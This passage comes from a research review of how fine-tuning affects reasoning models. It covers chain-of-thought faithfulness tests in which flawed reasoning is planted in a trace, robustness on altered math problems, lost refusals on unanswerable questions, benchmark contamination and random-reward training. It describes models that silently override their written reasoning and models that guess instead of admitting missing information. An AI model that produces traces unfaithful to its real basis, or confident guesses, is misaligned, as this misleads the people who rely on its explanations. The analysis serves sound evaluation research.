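| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 32B | 39.8% | 91.3% |
| DeepSeek | DeepSeek-R1, 70B | 35.6% | 92.5% |
| xAI | Grok-4, non-reasoning | 7.2% | 6.5% |
| xAI | Grok-4, reasoning | 1.4% | 15.7% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Pro | not available | 53.7% |

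The OpenAI and DeepSeek results fit the conclusion, but Grok-4's don't. Its reasoning mode had lower necessity than its non-reasoning mode on film reviews and only modestly higher on GSM8K. Basu and Chakraborty class Grok-4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro as models that produce thinking text without this kind of reinforcement learning. But they classified Grok-4 by its behaviour, and xAI hasn't disclosed how it trained the reasoning mode. The argument is therefore circular, because they use the low scores both to label the model and to support the explanation based on that label. Nemotron-Ultra, which they put in the same group, had 88.7% necessity on GSM8K, slightly more than o4-mini.

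The DeepSeek comparison has a different problem. The two R1 models are the same sizes as Qwen and Llama models that DeepSeek trained by SFT on DeepSeek-R1's traces. If Basu and Chakraborty tested those models, the high scores are evidence about SFT rather than reinforcement learning.

Even o4-mini's results are hard to interpret. Each film review in this test is either positive or negative, so guessing would match the original answer about half the time. Given a single sentence of its reasoning, o4-mini matched its original answer only 1.6% of the time. It probably often failed to give a usable answer, which could also have inflated its necessity score.

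A low score can also mislead, because a trace may contain the same information twice. Kimi-K2.5 solved 96% of GSM8K problems when it wrote out its steps and 2% when it answered directly, so it clearly needed the written steps. But deleting any one sentence from the trace changed its answer only about 1% of the time.

### A wrong opening planted in the trace

The tests conflict most directly when a researcher starts a model's trace with a mistake. *RFEval* includes a question about how many diagonals a regular octagon has, with the options 8, 16, 17 and 20. The right formula is *n*(*n* − 3)/2, which gives 20, but the planted reasoning uses *n*(*n* − 4)/2, which gives 16. If a model normally answers 20, it could respond in four ways:

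| Outcome | Reasoning after the planted text | Answer | Robust? | Consistent? | Answer changed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open correction | Points out the wrong formula and gets 20 | 20 | Yes | Yes | No |
| Silent override | Continues to 16 | 20 | Yes | No | No |
| Misled | Continues to 16 | 16 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Unexplained error | Continues to 16 | 17 | No | No | Yes |

A robustness test scores an open correction the same as a silent override, a consistency test scores it the same as a misled response, and only the open correction passes both. But a simple test of causal dependence checks whether the answer changed, so it scores the misled response and the unexplained error higher than the open correction and the silent override.

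Training that turns misled responses into silent overrides would therefore appear as an improvement on the robustness test and a decline on the other two. Li and colleagues cite Jia and Mu's finding that models follow a corrupted step less after training for reasoning, but that finding alone doesn't show whether the models corrected the step openly or ignored it.

Silent overrides help explain why the most robust vision-language models that Zhao and colleagues tested were also the most inconsistent. But those models were the most inconsistent even on unaltered questions, so planted text can't be the only cause.

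When reasoning is planted, the gap in AUROC between SpaceR (0.945) and Vision-R1 (0.637) suggests how the more robust models resist it. SpaceR seems to keep answers it already strongly favoured, regardless of the planted text, while Vision-R1 often follows that text even when it had favoured the right answer. Zhao and colleagues observe that models like Vision-R1 are often more consistent because they follow the planted reasoning to its wrong conclusion.

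The contrast is smaller than the paper's discussion suggests when it compares 0.958 for SpaceR with 0.565 for Vision-R1. Both figures come from the prompt that removes written reasoning, but SpaceR's is based on the probability of the correct letter and Vision-R1's on entropy. With the probability predictor for both models, the figures are 0.958 and 0.818. With a wrong caption in the prompt, they are 0.722 and 0.653, so the models differ most clearly when the false claim is in the trace. AUROC also depends only on the answers, so it can't distinguish open corrections from silent overrides.

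Basu and Chakraborty report a related pattern in text models. Models whose individual reasoning steps mattered more to their answers were also more likely to agree with a user's mistaken opinion. A model that relies on the text in its context can be easier to mislead with incorrect text.

### Combining consistency and causal influence

*RFEval* tries to measure both properties with one score. It contains 7,186 questions on code, mathematics, logic, tables, medical abstracts, law and paper reviews, each paired with flawed reasoning that leads to a wrong answer. OpenAI's o3 wrote the flawed reasoning, and GPT-5 filtered out weak examples.

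Han and colleagues run each model twice, once normally and once with the flawed reasoning at the start of its trace. They keep only the pairs in which the planted conclusion differs from the model's own. Each pair then receives a score of 1 or 0:

faithful = *C*(normal) × *C*(planted) × *I*

*C* is 1 if a response is consistent, meaning that the new reasoning keeps the planted text's conclusion or explicitly identifies a flaw in it, and the answer does the same with the new reasoning's conclusion. *I*, for causal influence, is 1 if the reasoning's conclusion or the final answer differs between the two runs.

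This is a stricter standard of consistency than that of Zhao and colleagues, whose judge compares only the last conclusion of the trace with the answer. If a model dropped the planted octagon formula without comment, started again and reached 20, their judge would pass it, but *RFEval* would not. In OpenAI's two gpt-oss models, more than 85% of the breaks in consistency after planted reasoning occurred between the planted text and the new reasoning.

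The scoring formula counts a misled response as faithful. In the octagon example, the model consistently follows the wrong formula and gets 16 instead of its original 20, so the pair scores 1. If the model openly corrects the error and returns to 20, its response is also consistent, but neither the conclusion nor the answer has changed from the normal run, so *I* is 0 and the pair fails. Han and colleagues give open correction as an example of a faithful response, but under their formula it can pass only if the model reaches a different conclusion from its original one.

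Across 12 open-weight models, 49.7% of the pairs were unfaithful. The average faithfulness score was 70% on law, but 28% on mathematics and 24% on code. Han and colleagues suggest that a model has to repair an error to finish a mathematical or programming task, and often does so without mentioning it, while a legal question leaves more room to argue for the planted conclusion. The quality of the planted reasoning may also have affected the scores. Human reviewers who checked a sample approved all the legal examples, but only 75% of those in mathematics and 65% of those in code.

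After adjusting for differences between models and tasks, Han and colleagues found a correlation of only 0.09 between accuracy and faithfulness, which was not statistically significant.

Their evidence about training comes from two model families with versions published at different stages of training. In each cell, the first figure is the faithfulness score, and the second is the share of questions on which the planted conclusion opposed the model's own.

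| Version | MiMo-7B | Olmo-3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 59.3% (69%) | 65.9% (42%) |
| SFT only | 60.1% (74%) | 61.4% (70%) |
| Reinforcement learning only | 58.7% (54%) | not tested |
| SFT, then reinforcement learning | 46.3% (72%) | 50.9% (73%) |

The second and last rows give the most informative comparison because their shares of usable questions are similar. Between them, the score fell by almost 14 points in MiMo and by more than 10 in Olmo. The final MiMo score is based on more than 5,000 pairs, so the drop is far too large to be sampling error. However, reinforcement learning by itself left MiMo's score almost unchanged, so the result applies to reinforcement learning after SFT, not to reinforcement learning in general.

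Han and colleagues attribute the drop to rewards for format and correct answers, which don't require a coherent trace. They applied a published reward for step-by-step reasoning to responses from four models that had been trained on DeepSeek-R1's traces. Inconsistent responses earned slightly more on average (0.67) than consistent ones (0.63). Such a reward would not have discouraged inconsistency, but this doesn't show that the reward caused the drop in MiMo or Olmo.

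The formula may explain part of the drop. A response that is consistent but fails on causal influence must have openly rejected the planted reasoning and returned to its original conclusion, yet the formula counts it as unfaithful. In the final version of MiMo, 69% of the unfaithful pairs failed on causal influence, compared with 38% in the version trained only with reinforcement learning. Some of these responses may also have been inconsistent, so the number of open corrections is uncertain. If there were many, the score would have fallen partly because the model had become better at catching mistakes.

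Han and colleagues ran into a similar problem when they tested commercial models, which don't let outsiders write the start of a trace. They put the flawed reasoning into an earlier turn of the conversation and asked the model to continue. On mathematics, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5.1 scored 13%. GPT-5.1 often treated the flawed reasoning as someone else's work and criticised it, which lowered its score even when the criticism was correct, so they left both models out of their main comparison.

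## Does fine-tuning make models brittle, or were they brittle before?

Some reports of brittle reasoning models don't compare the fine-tuned model with its starting model on altered questions, or make little use of the comparison, so they don't establish whether fine-tuning caused the weakness. In studies that do compare the two, reinforcement learning has usually raised accuracy on altered mathematics problems. Fine-tuning has most clearly weakened models' ability to recognise unanswerable questions and, in the case of supervised fine-tuning (SFT), their performance on tasks outside mathematics.

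### New numbers in competition problems

*VAR-MATH* (Yao, Cheng and Tan, 2025) turned the numbers in competition problems into variables. In one problem, Alicia and Beth live 45 miles apart and cycle towards each other at 18 and 12 miles per hour, so they meet 27 miles from Alicia's city. In the template, Alicia's speed is *x* and Beth's is 30 − *x*, so the answer is 1.5*x*. If Alicia rode at 14 miles per hour, they would meet 21 miles from her city.

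Yao and colleagues applied this method to the 2023 American Mathematics Competitions (AMC) and the 2024 and 2025 American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME). They could vary 37 of the 40 AMC problems and 49 of the 60 AIME problems, with up to five versions of each. If a model has a probability *p*ₖ of solving version *k*, and a problem has *K* versions, the two scores for that problem are:

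loose score = (*p*₁ + *p*₂ + … + *p*_K) ÷ *K*

strict score = *p*₁ × *p*₂ × … × *p*_K

The loose score is ordinary accuracy averaged over the versions. The strict score gives credit only when the model solves every version of a problem. Yao and colleagues recommend the strict score because a model that understands a problem should be able to solve it with any numbers.

However, the strict score is lower than ordinary accuracy even if new numbers don't make a problem harder. Suppose a model solves the original problem 75% of the time and each of five versions 75% of the time, independently. It solves all five only 0.75⁵, or 24%, of the time, a drop of more than two-thirds, although no version is harder than the original. A fairer baseline would be how often the model answers the original question correctly five times out of five, but the *VAR-MATH* tables compare the strict score with accuracy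 on single attempts.

The fall also depends on how a model's successes are spread across problems. A model that always solved three-quarters of the problems and never solved the rest would also average 75%, but its strict score would be 75% too. The strict score therefore measures how reliably a model solves each problem as well as how well it handles new numbers.

Three of the tuned models can be compared directly with their starting models. Each cell below gives, all as percentages, accuracy on the original questions, then the loose score, then the strict score.

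| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-MATH-7B (starting model) | 36.9 → 22.7 → 2.0 | 10.8 → 7.9 → 3.2 | 4.8 → 3.2 → 0.0 |
| Oat-Zero-7B | 65.6 → 54.4 → 36.8 | 34.0 → 22.3 → 12.8 | 9.2 → 8.4 → 1.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B (starting model) | 33.4 → 27.4 → 3.1 | 8.8 → 7.9 → 2.3 | 3.5 → 2.8 → 0.0 |
| DAPO-Qwen-32B | 92.3 → 85.7 → 69.8 | 51.7 → 50.9 → 29.8 | 37.3 → 32.2 → 21.2 |
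| SRPO-Qwen-32B | 86.7 → 73.9 → 51.5 | 55.6 → 46.9 → 29.2 | 26.5 → 25.2 → 14.5 |

On the AMC problems, Oat-Zero-7B falls from 65.6% to 36.8% on the strict score, but its starting model falls further, from 36.9% to 2.0%. All three tuned models score higher than their starting models on every measure in the table.

There is some evidence that fine-tuning widens the gap between original accuracy and the loose score. On AIME 2024, the gap is 2.9 points for Qwen2.5-MATH-7B and 11.7 for Oat-Zero-7B. It also grows by more than four points for SRPO on the AMC and AIME 2024, and for DAPO on AIME 2025. In the other five comparisons, it either shrinks or grows by less than a point.

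Higher accuracy explains some of this widening. In seven of the nine comparisons, the tuned model loses a smaller share of its original accuracy than its starting model does. The exceptions are Oat-Zero (34%, compared with 27% for its starting model) and SRPO (16%, compared with 10%), both on AIME 2024. That test has only 30 original problems, and scores on it typically varied by several points between samples.

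Yao and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning risks strengthening memorisation and narrow shortcuts. Contamination may well explain some of the drops, but the starting models had drops too, so much of the weakness was there before this training.

### Which starting model?

The comparison is reliable only if it pairs each tuned model with the model it was trained from. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with reinforcement learning on MATH problems, without SFT first, to produce Oat-Zero-7B. DAPO and SRPO both started from Qwen2.5-32B.

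Other models in *VAR-MATH* have more complicated training histories. According to *Skywork Open Reasoner 1 Technical Report* (2025), Skywork-OR1-Math-7B started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, which Yao and colleagues didn't test. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that DeepSeek-AI made that model by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-Math-7B on 800,000 examples. Comparing Skywork's model with Qwen2.5-Math-7B would therefore measure the combined effects of supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning.

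Light-R1-7B-DS began from the same distilled model. Yao and colleagues group it with the models trained by reinforcement learning, but *Light-R1* (2025) describes SFT on about 3,000 examples. The base model of SimpleRL-Zoo-7B is unclear, because *SimpleRL-Zoo* (2025) covers both Qwen-2.5-7B and Qwen-2.5-Math-7B, and *VAR-MATH* doesn't specify which version it tested.

The headline averages in *VAR-MATH* similarly mix the starting model with models trained by reinforcement learning. The paper's summary reports large drops for the trained models, especially small ones, averaging 47.9% on the AMC, 58.8% on AIME 2024 and 72.9% on AIME 2025. These figures match the average strict-score decline of all six 7-billion-parameter models in the tables, including the starting model, Qwen2.5-MATH-7B. Without it, the average declines are 38.5%, 56.6% and 67.4%.

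### Problems far from the training data

Fine-tuning could also harm a model on problems unlike those it trained on. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, tested this by using a second model to represent about 45,000 mathematics problems as points, with similar problems close together. They selected 2,000 tightly clustered problems and used them to train a Qwen2.5 model by reinforcement learning. They then tested it, along with its starting model, on five sets of 80 problems at increasing distances from the training cluster. These are the accuracies, in per cent:

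| Model | Nearest | Second | Third | Fourth | Farthest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 28.75 | 42.50 | 43.75 | 46.25 | 47.50 |
| After training | 46.25 | 43.25 | 43.75 | 45.00 | 45.00 |

Chen and colleagues call the result on the two farthest sets a "performance inversion" and conclude that training on a narrow set of problems can be "actively harmful". But each question is worth 1.25 points, so the trained model got only one fewer question right on the fourth set and two fewer on the farthest. Even if the two models differed on only two questions in the farthest set, both differences would favor the same model half the time by chance. The 43.25% reported for the second set also can't come from a single run on 80 questions, since 34 right answers give 42.5% and 35 give 43.75%.

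The gain of 14 questions on the nearest set is much larger. The experiment is good evidence that the benefit faded as problems became less like the training data, so a test on similar problems would overstate the model's improvement elsewhere. This resembles a widened gap, but there is no clear absolute loss.

"Distance" is also a rough measure here. According to the appendix, Chen and colleagues calculated it on a two-dimensional map made with t-SNE, which keeps close neighbours together but can distort longer distances. The order of the three farthest sets may therefore not mean much.

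Another of their experiments shows that small losses can be unstable. They trained models on MATH problems of one difficulty level and tested them on all five. After training on the easiest problems, a model with 3 billion parameters fell from 43.5% to 41% on the hardest. In a second experiment, with different test questions and a different way of choosing which checkpoint to test, a model of the same size with the same kind of training rose from 22.5% to 32.5% on the hardest problems. The small loss in the first experiment is therefore weak evidence that training on easy problems does harm.

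### Problems with false rules

Chen and colleagues also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite MATH problems to include a false rule that the model being tested had to follow. The usual way to count the divisors of 12 is to write it as 2² × 3¹, add 1 to each exponent and multiply the results, which gives 3 × 2 = 6. In one altered problem, the rule is to add the results instead, which gives 5. The tuned model did not follow this rule and answered 6.

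Two models trained by reinforcement learning on MATH did much worse on these problems. Accuracy fell from 64.2% to 36.0% for the 3-billion-parameter model, and from 74.8% to 41.2% for the 7-billion-parameter one.

The main results and appendix leave out both starting models, so the test shows a weakness in the tuned models but can't show whether fine-tuning caused it. Chen and colleagues suggest that the models recite rules from pre-training, which would mean the problem began before fine-tuning.

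The starting models' scores on altered problems are missing, and they would show whether fine-tuning made each model more brittle. Chen and colleagues report that the larger starting model scored 68.8% on ordinary MATH questions. Its tuned version scored 33.6 points lower on altered problems than on ordinary ones. If the starting model scored above 35.2% on the altered problems, training widened the gap. If it scored above 41.2%, which is the tuned model's score, training also lowered accuracy on those problems. A score below 35.2% would mean that training narrowed the gap.

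Some failures may also reflect flaws in the questions. One problem defines average speed as time divided by distance and asks for the speed of a car that travels 120 km in 2 hours. The expected answer is 1/60 km/h, but time divided by distance gives hours per kilometre. A model that answers 60 km/h has ignored the false rule, but its answer has the right units for speed.

### Base models and instruction-tuned models

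In *Do Instruction-Tuned Models Always Perform Better Than Base Models?*, Munjal, Christophe and colleagues (2026) compared models before and after instruction tuning, which trains them to follow instructions. Instruction tuning doesn't always train a model to reason, but it raises the same question about what fine-tuning changes. The models sometimes scored much higher before tuning. On GSM8K questions without worked examples in the prompt, Llama3-70B scored 90.8% before instruction tuning and 58.2% after.

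However, the comparison gave the base models a better chance. The score counts a question as solved if any of 20 attempts is right. Munjal and colleagues made each base model start its attempts with 20 different tokens, which encourages different solutions. For the instruction-tuned models, they drew 20 samples at a temperature of 0.05, which makes most attempts nearly identical.

Variation among attempts can greatly raise the chance that at least one is right. If each attempt has a 20% chance of success, at least one of 20 independent attempts is right 98.8% of the time, compared with 20% if all the attempts are identical. The prompts also differed, since only the instruction-tuned models had to put their reasoning and answer in a structured data format.

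When the prompt contained eight worked examples, Llama3-70B's base version led the instruction-tuned version by only 3.9 points, 95.4% to 91.5%. Instruction tuning may have made the model more dependent on such examples, but this comparison can't separate that effect from the effect of different sampling.

Base models also did better in six of eight comparisons on MedCalc, a test of medical calculations. The two largest differences involve SmolLM-3B and Llama3-3B, whose base versions have identical scores in six of the seven categories. Two different models are unlikely to match this closely, so one row may contain a copying error.

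Munjal and colleagues tested models on Math-Perturb-Hard, a set of 279 problems changed so that familiar solution methods no longer work. Qwen3-14B scored 78.0% on ordinary MATH questions but 39.8% on these. With a different answer-checking program, it scored 84.4% and 68.1%, a drop less than half as large. Their table includes no base models, so it can't show whether instruction tuning made any of the models less robust.

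None of these results establishes that instruction tuning caused an absolute loss or widened the gap. Munjal and colleagues make no causal claim and leave a comparison with identical sampling to future work.

### Questions that have no answer

Shi and colleagues' experiments on unanswerable questions provide much stronger evidence of harm. Before reinforcement learning, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct declined to answer 30% of 600 unanswerable word problems written by people. Afterward it declined 8%, a drop of 22 percentage points, which is far too large to be chance.

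In this case, the model was already brittle before training, and training made it more so. The starting model answered 70% of questions that had no answer, and the trained model answered 92%.

The reward explains why refusals would decline. Every question in ordinary training had an answer, and the model received a reward of 1 for giving it and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with a 5% chance of being right averaged 0.05, so guessing never scored lower on average than refusing.

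A response counted as a refusal only if the model put "I don't know" in its final answer box. A model that explained that information was missing but still put a number in the box would count as having answered. Some of the decline could therefore come from a change in what the model wrote in the box, not in its ability to detect missing information. Either change does the same harm to someone who uses only the final answer.

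Shi and colleagues then replaced 10% of the training questions with unanswerable versions written by OpenAI's o3-mini, and rewarded the model for declining to answer them. The table shows results, in per cent, for ordinary reinforcement learning and for training with this mixture. SelfAware is a set of factual questions that nobody can answer, such as where all aliens are.

| Model | Refusals, word problems | Refusals, SelfAware | Accuracy, GSM8K | Accuracy, AMC 2023 |
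|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 → 81 | 1 → 94 | 90 → 88 | 55 → 47 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 8 → 85 | 9 → 99 | 90 → 85 | 57 → 50 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 0 → 4 | 16 → 35 | 80 → 80 | 57 → 47 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0 → 79 | 1 → 70 | 83 → 79 | 15 → 12 |

The remedy worked very well on unanswerable questions for the three larger models. Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct ended up refusing far more of the word problems than it had before any reinforcement learning. The smallest model needed a mixture with at least 30% unanswerable questions.

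However, accuracy fell on some answerable questions, especially the harder AMC problems, and the new reward helps to explain why. Suppose the model gives a question a probability *u* of being unanswerable, and has a probability *a* of solving it if it is answerable. On average, refusing earns *u* and answering earns (1 − *u*)*a*. If the model can't tell the two kinds of question apart and 10% are unanswerable, refusing earns more whenever *a* is below about 11%. If half are unanswerable, refusing earns more unless the model is certain to solve the answerable ones.

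The model therefore has to learn to recognise unanswerable questions, or it will also refuse hard ones that it could sometimes solve. With a half-and-half mixture, average accuracy on answerable questions fell from about 55% to 45% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 36% to 25% for Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but stayed fairly stable for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct.

The refusal rates of up to 99% on SelfAware are harder to interpret, because the answerable questions in Shi and colleagues' tests came from mathematics and related subjects, not general knowledge. The models may have learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge outside mathematics, as Shi and colleagues argue, or they may have learned to refuse factual questions of any kind.

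### From mathematics to other tasks

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, tested whether gains in mathematics come at the expense of other abilities. They trained two copies of Qwen3-14B-Base on about 47,000 mathematics problems, one with SFT on traces from Qwen3-32B that had reached the right answer, and the other with reinforcement learning (GRPO) that rewarded correct answers. The table gives accuracy in per cent for the starting model and both trained versions.

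| Test | Starting model | After SFT | After reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of four mathematics tests | 27.7 | 49.8 | 53.8 |
| GPQA (science) | 42.6 | 55.9 | 57.7 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 29.7 | 21.9 | 40.6 |
| HeadQA (medical examinations) | 37.6 | 34.8 | 40.2 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 69.2 | 42.3 | 70.0 |
| MC-TACO (common sense about time) | 67.7 | 38.2 | 74.0 |
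| HaluEval (recognising false content) | 35.7 | 2.3 | 40.7 |

SFT nearly doubled the model's average accuracy in mathematics but made it worse at programming, following instructions and common sense. Reinforcement learning raised the score on all 12 tests in the study. Because both versions started from the same model, this is good evidence that SFT caused the losses and that gains in mathematics don't require them. Shi, Han and colleagues also found that SFT on mathematics sharply lowered a model's score on everyday knowledge.

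The scores may exaggerate the losses, however. HaluEval asks models to judge whether content is true, so guessing between two options should give about 50%. A score of 2.3% suggests that the model often failed to answer in the form the scoring program expected. Huan and colleagues also found that the model brought habits from mathematics into unrelated tasks, such as repeatedly inserting words like "Wait" and "Alternatively" into a resignation email. Even if it kept more knowledge than its score suggests, the model had become less useful for these tasks.

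To summarise transfer in one number, Huan and colleagues define a transferability index:

index = 100 × (average relative change on other tasks ÷ average relative change in mathematics)

A negative index means that other tasks got worse on average while mathematics improved. But a very low starting score on one task can dominate the index. A second SFT model, trained on responses written without extended thinking, had an index of 741.5 for other reasoning tasks, compared with 79.6 for the model trained with reinforcement learning. The SFT model did worse than its starting model on programming and medical questions, but its accuracy on a planning test rose from 10.7% to 69.3%, which outweighed those losses.

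Huan and colleagues also compared published models with their starting models. For tasks that need little reasoning, the index was negative for all nine SFT models and positive for five of the six trained by reinforcement learning. The sixth, DAPO-Qwen-32B, had an index of −6.8. In *VAR-MATH*, the same model did better than its starting model on problems with new numbers in all three competitions. A model can therefore become more accurate on altered mathematics problems while losing a little ability elsewhere.

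The difference may arise because the model learned from another model's traces in SFT and from its own attempts in reinforcement learning. On instruction-following prompts, reinforcement learning barely changed the model's token probabilities. The KL divergence from the starting model, which measures that change, was 0.019, compared with 0.283 for the second SFT model. GRPO's penalty for drift was switched off, so it can't explain the small change.

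A later version of the abstract of *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?* supports this explanation. It attributes good transfer mainly to training on the model's own outputs, whether by reinforcement learning or supervised learning. The harm may therefore come from imitating another model's traces, not from supervised learning itself.

The length of training may matter too. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* found that accuracy on other tasks can fall early in SFT, then recover and improve with more training, depending on the data and the starting model. Huan and colleagues trained their SFT models for one and a half passes through the data, so they may have tested the models during this dip. Testing later checkpoints would show whether the losses last.

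## How much of a headline gain is real improvement?

A benchmark score can rise because training brought out memorised answers, or because researchers tested the base and fine-tuned models under different conditions. In either case, the model may have lost robustness or faithfulness in return for little real improvement. Both problems affect published results, though some large gains remain under stricter tests.

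### Questions the model had already seen

Developers pre-train language models on web pages, some of which contain benchmark problems and their solutions. A model may store an answer without reliably producing it when asked. RLVR rewards a remembered answer as much as one the model works out, so it can raise a benchmark score by making recall more likely, even if the model gets no better at new problems.

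In *Reasoning or Memorization?*, Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) gave models the first part of a benchmark question and let them continue. One question in MATH-500, a widely used set of 500 MATH problems, begins "For how many positive integers *n* > 1 is". Qwen2.5-7B wrote the rest of the original question from those words alone, asking when 2²⁴ is a perfect *n*th power, and gave the right answer, 7. Llama3.1-8B wrote a different question, about divisors.

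The table shows the percentage of questions that each model completed word for word from the first 60% of the text.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6 | 21.2 | 3.8 |
| AMC | 42.2 | 33.7 | 0 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 13.3 | 0 |
| AIME 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Minerva | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| LiveMathBench, May 2025 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

This is strong evidence that Qwen2.5's training data included many of the older competition questions. Qwen2.5-Math-7B also correctly answered 53.6% of the MATH-500 questions after seeing only 60% of each, compared with 2.4% for Llama. But the test can't show how many of Qwen's correct answers to full questions come from memory, because a model may remember a problem and also be able to solve it.

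*The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Tu, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern in the newer Qwen3 models. Given only the first 80% of each question, Qwen3-14B-Base correctly answered 58.2% of MATH-500 but none of AIME 2025. Qwen models had no consistent advantage over Llama on SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, so they aren't simply better at finishing truncated questions.

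### Rewards from a coin toss

If training only brings out abilities a model already has, it may not need accurate rewards. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with random rewards, and its accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 percentage points. Rewarding the model for matching wrong answers raised accuracy by 24.1 points. Correct rewards raised it by 29.1 points, according to the version of the paper presented at a conference in 2026.

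Part of each gain reflects a low starting score. The untrained model scored 49.4% in that experiment, but Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025), in *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, measured 64.3% for the same model with settings chosen to suit it. Against that higher baseline, random rewards added about 6 points and correct rewards about 14, although the final scores come from a different test set-up. *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* reports that an irrelevant prompt improved the untrained model's score by 19.4% over the default prompt. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu argue that a model trained by reinforcement learning should at least beat its starting model when that model gets a few worked examples in the prompt.

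Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment and found that random rewards helped Qwen2.5-Math-7B on MATH-500 but not Llama3.1-8B-Instruct. To separate memory from mathematical skill, they then generated new arithmetic problems with 5 or 10 steps. The answers often have long decimals, so they gave partial credit for a close answer. If *a* is the model's answer and *b* the right one, then, leaving out a tiny constant that prevents division by zero,

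reward = 1 − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*|, 1) − 0.5 × min(|*a* − *b*| ÷ |*b*|, 1)

An answer of 100.5 instead of 100 earns about 0.75.

With accurate rewards, Qwen2.5-Math-7B improved steadily and eventually beat the best of 16 attempts by the untrained model. Random rewards produced at most small, unstable gains on the 5-step problems, and these faded on the 10-step problems. Performance collapsed when Wu and colleagues inverted the reward so that worse answers earned more.

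They conclude that contamination explains the random-reward gains on MATH-500. Their results support this, but the two tests also differ in other ways. MATH-500 counts correct answers to varied problems, while the arithmetic test measures how close each answer is to the correct one. Long calculations may also leave less room for a better method or format to help.

Shao and colleagues proposed that random rewards amplify useful habits. Interconnects' *Reinforcement learning with random rewards actually works with Qwen 2.5* describes one such habit, reasoning in computer code. The share of responses that used it rose from about 65% to more than 90% during training with spurious rewards, and accuracy rose with it.

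One proposed explanation for how random rewards could strengthen a model's existing habits is clipping, the limit that GRPO places on each update. With a typical setting, training stops pushing a token's probability up once it has risen by 20%. A token with a probability of 0.5 reaches that limit at 0.6, but one at 0.85 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.02. Clipping therefore holds back unlikely tokens more than likely ones. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute this explanation in *Exploration vs Exploitation*. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, clipping affected no more than 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often improved when they turned it off.

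### Gains on problems nobody had seen

Chen, Li and colleagues also found that random rewards improved a Llama model that DeepSeek had fine-tuned on DeepSeek-R1's traces. They present this as evidence that contamination isn't the cause, but they report that both the original Llama model and DeepSeek-R1 showed contamination on MATH-500.

They suggest that strong models benefit because random rewards misdirect less of their training. If *c* of *G* attempts are right, the expected loss of useful signal is

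*c*(*G* − *c*) ÷ *G*

For 16 attempts, the formula gives 4 when 8 are right, and 1.75 when either 14 or only 2 are right. It measures how much signal is missing compared with accurate rewards, so it can't explain why a model improves.

Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Probe with Participation Trophies*, provide better evidence that contamination isn't the whole explanation. They took checkpoints of OLMo-2-7B from different stages of its original training and trained each one with reinforcement learning on newly generated arithmetic problems. The checkpoint from the end of pre-training scored 2.5%. On average, random rewards added 4.3 points and correct rewards added 79.5. A slightly later checkpoint, which had begun training on more carefully selected data, started at 13.5% and gained an average of 26.8 points from random rewards. Four of its eight random-reward runs ended between 59% and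 77.5%.

The model couldn't have memorised these answers, but the effect of random rewards is erratic. Across 12 checkpoints from that later stage, the average change ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and only three checkpoints gained more than 10.

In another experiment, Mao and colleagues replaced the training questions with random tokens. One checkpoint's score rose from 20.5% to as much as 68.5% when they kept the instruction to solve a mathematics problem, but never exceeded 23% when they removed it. The model can't have learned arithmetic from meaningless questions, so training must have made it use an existing skill more reliably. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues, 2026) similarly concludes that reinforcement learning depends on whether the starting model already gives the desired behaviour enough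 probability.

Memorisation may still explain much of the effect in Qwen. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies network layers that it links to recalling memorised answers after training with spurious rewards. However, it counts a question as leaked if the model answered it wrongly before training and correctly afterwards, which would also include questions the model had learned to solve.

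The distinction matters to users because a gain from recall disappears on new questions, while a gain from using an existing skill more reliably can carry over, even if a better prompt would have achieved the same result.

### Training on the test questions

Chen and colleagues, who tested models on problems with false rules, also trained models on test questions deliberately. They fine-tuned one copy of a model on a benchmark's training questions and another on its test questions, then gave both copies the test. The Oracle Performance Gap (OPG) compares the results:

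OPG = (accuracy after training on test questions − accuracy after training on training questions) ÷ accuracy after training on test questions

The table gives their results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in per cent. DeepScaler is a collection of competition problems.

| Benchmark | Starting model | RLVR: training questions | RLVR: test questions | RLVR: OPG | SFT: training questions | SFT: test questions | SFT: OPG |
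|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 68.8 | 74.8 | 74.4 | −0.5 | 42.0 | 64.2 | 34.6 |
| GSM8K | 88.4 | 91.1 | 91.8 | 0.7 | 75.4 | 79.0 | 4.7 |
| DeepScaler | 35.7 | 44.7 | 42.6 | −5.1 | 23.5 | 36.8 | 36.0 |
| HeadQA | 52.2 | 75.1 | 75.6 | 0.7 | not reported | not reported | not reported |

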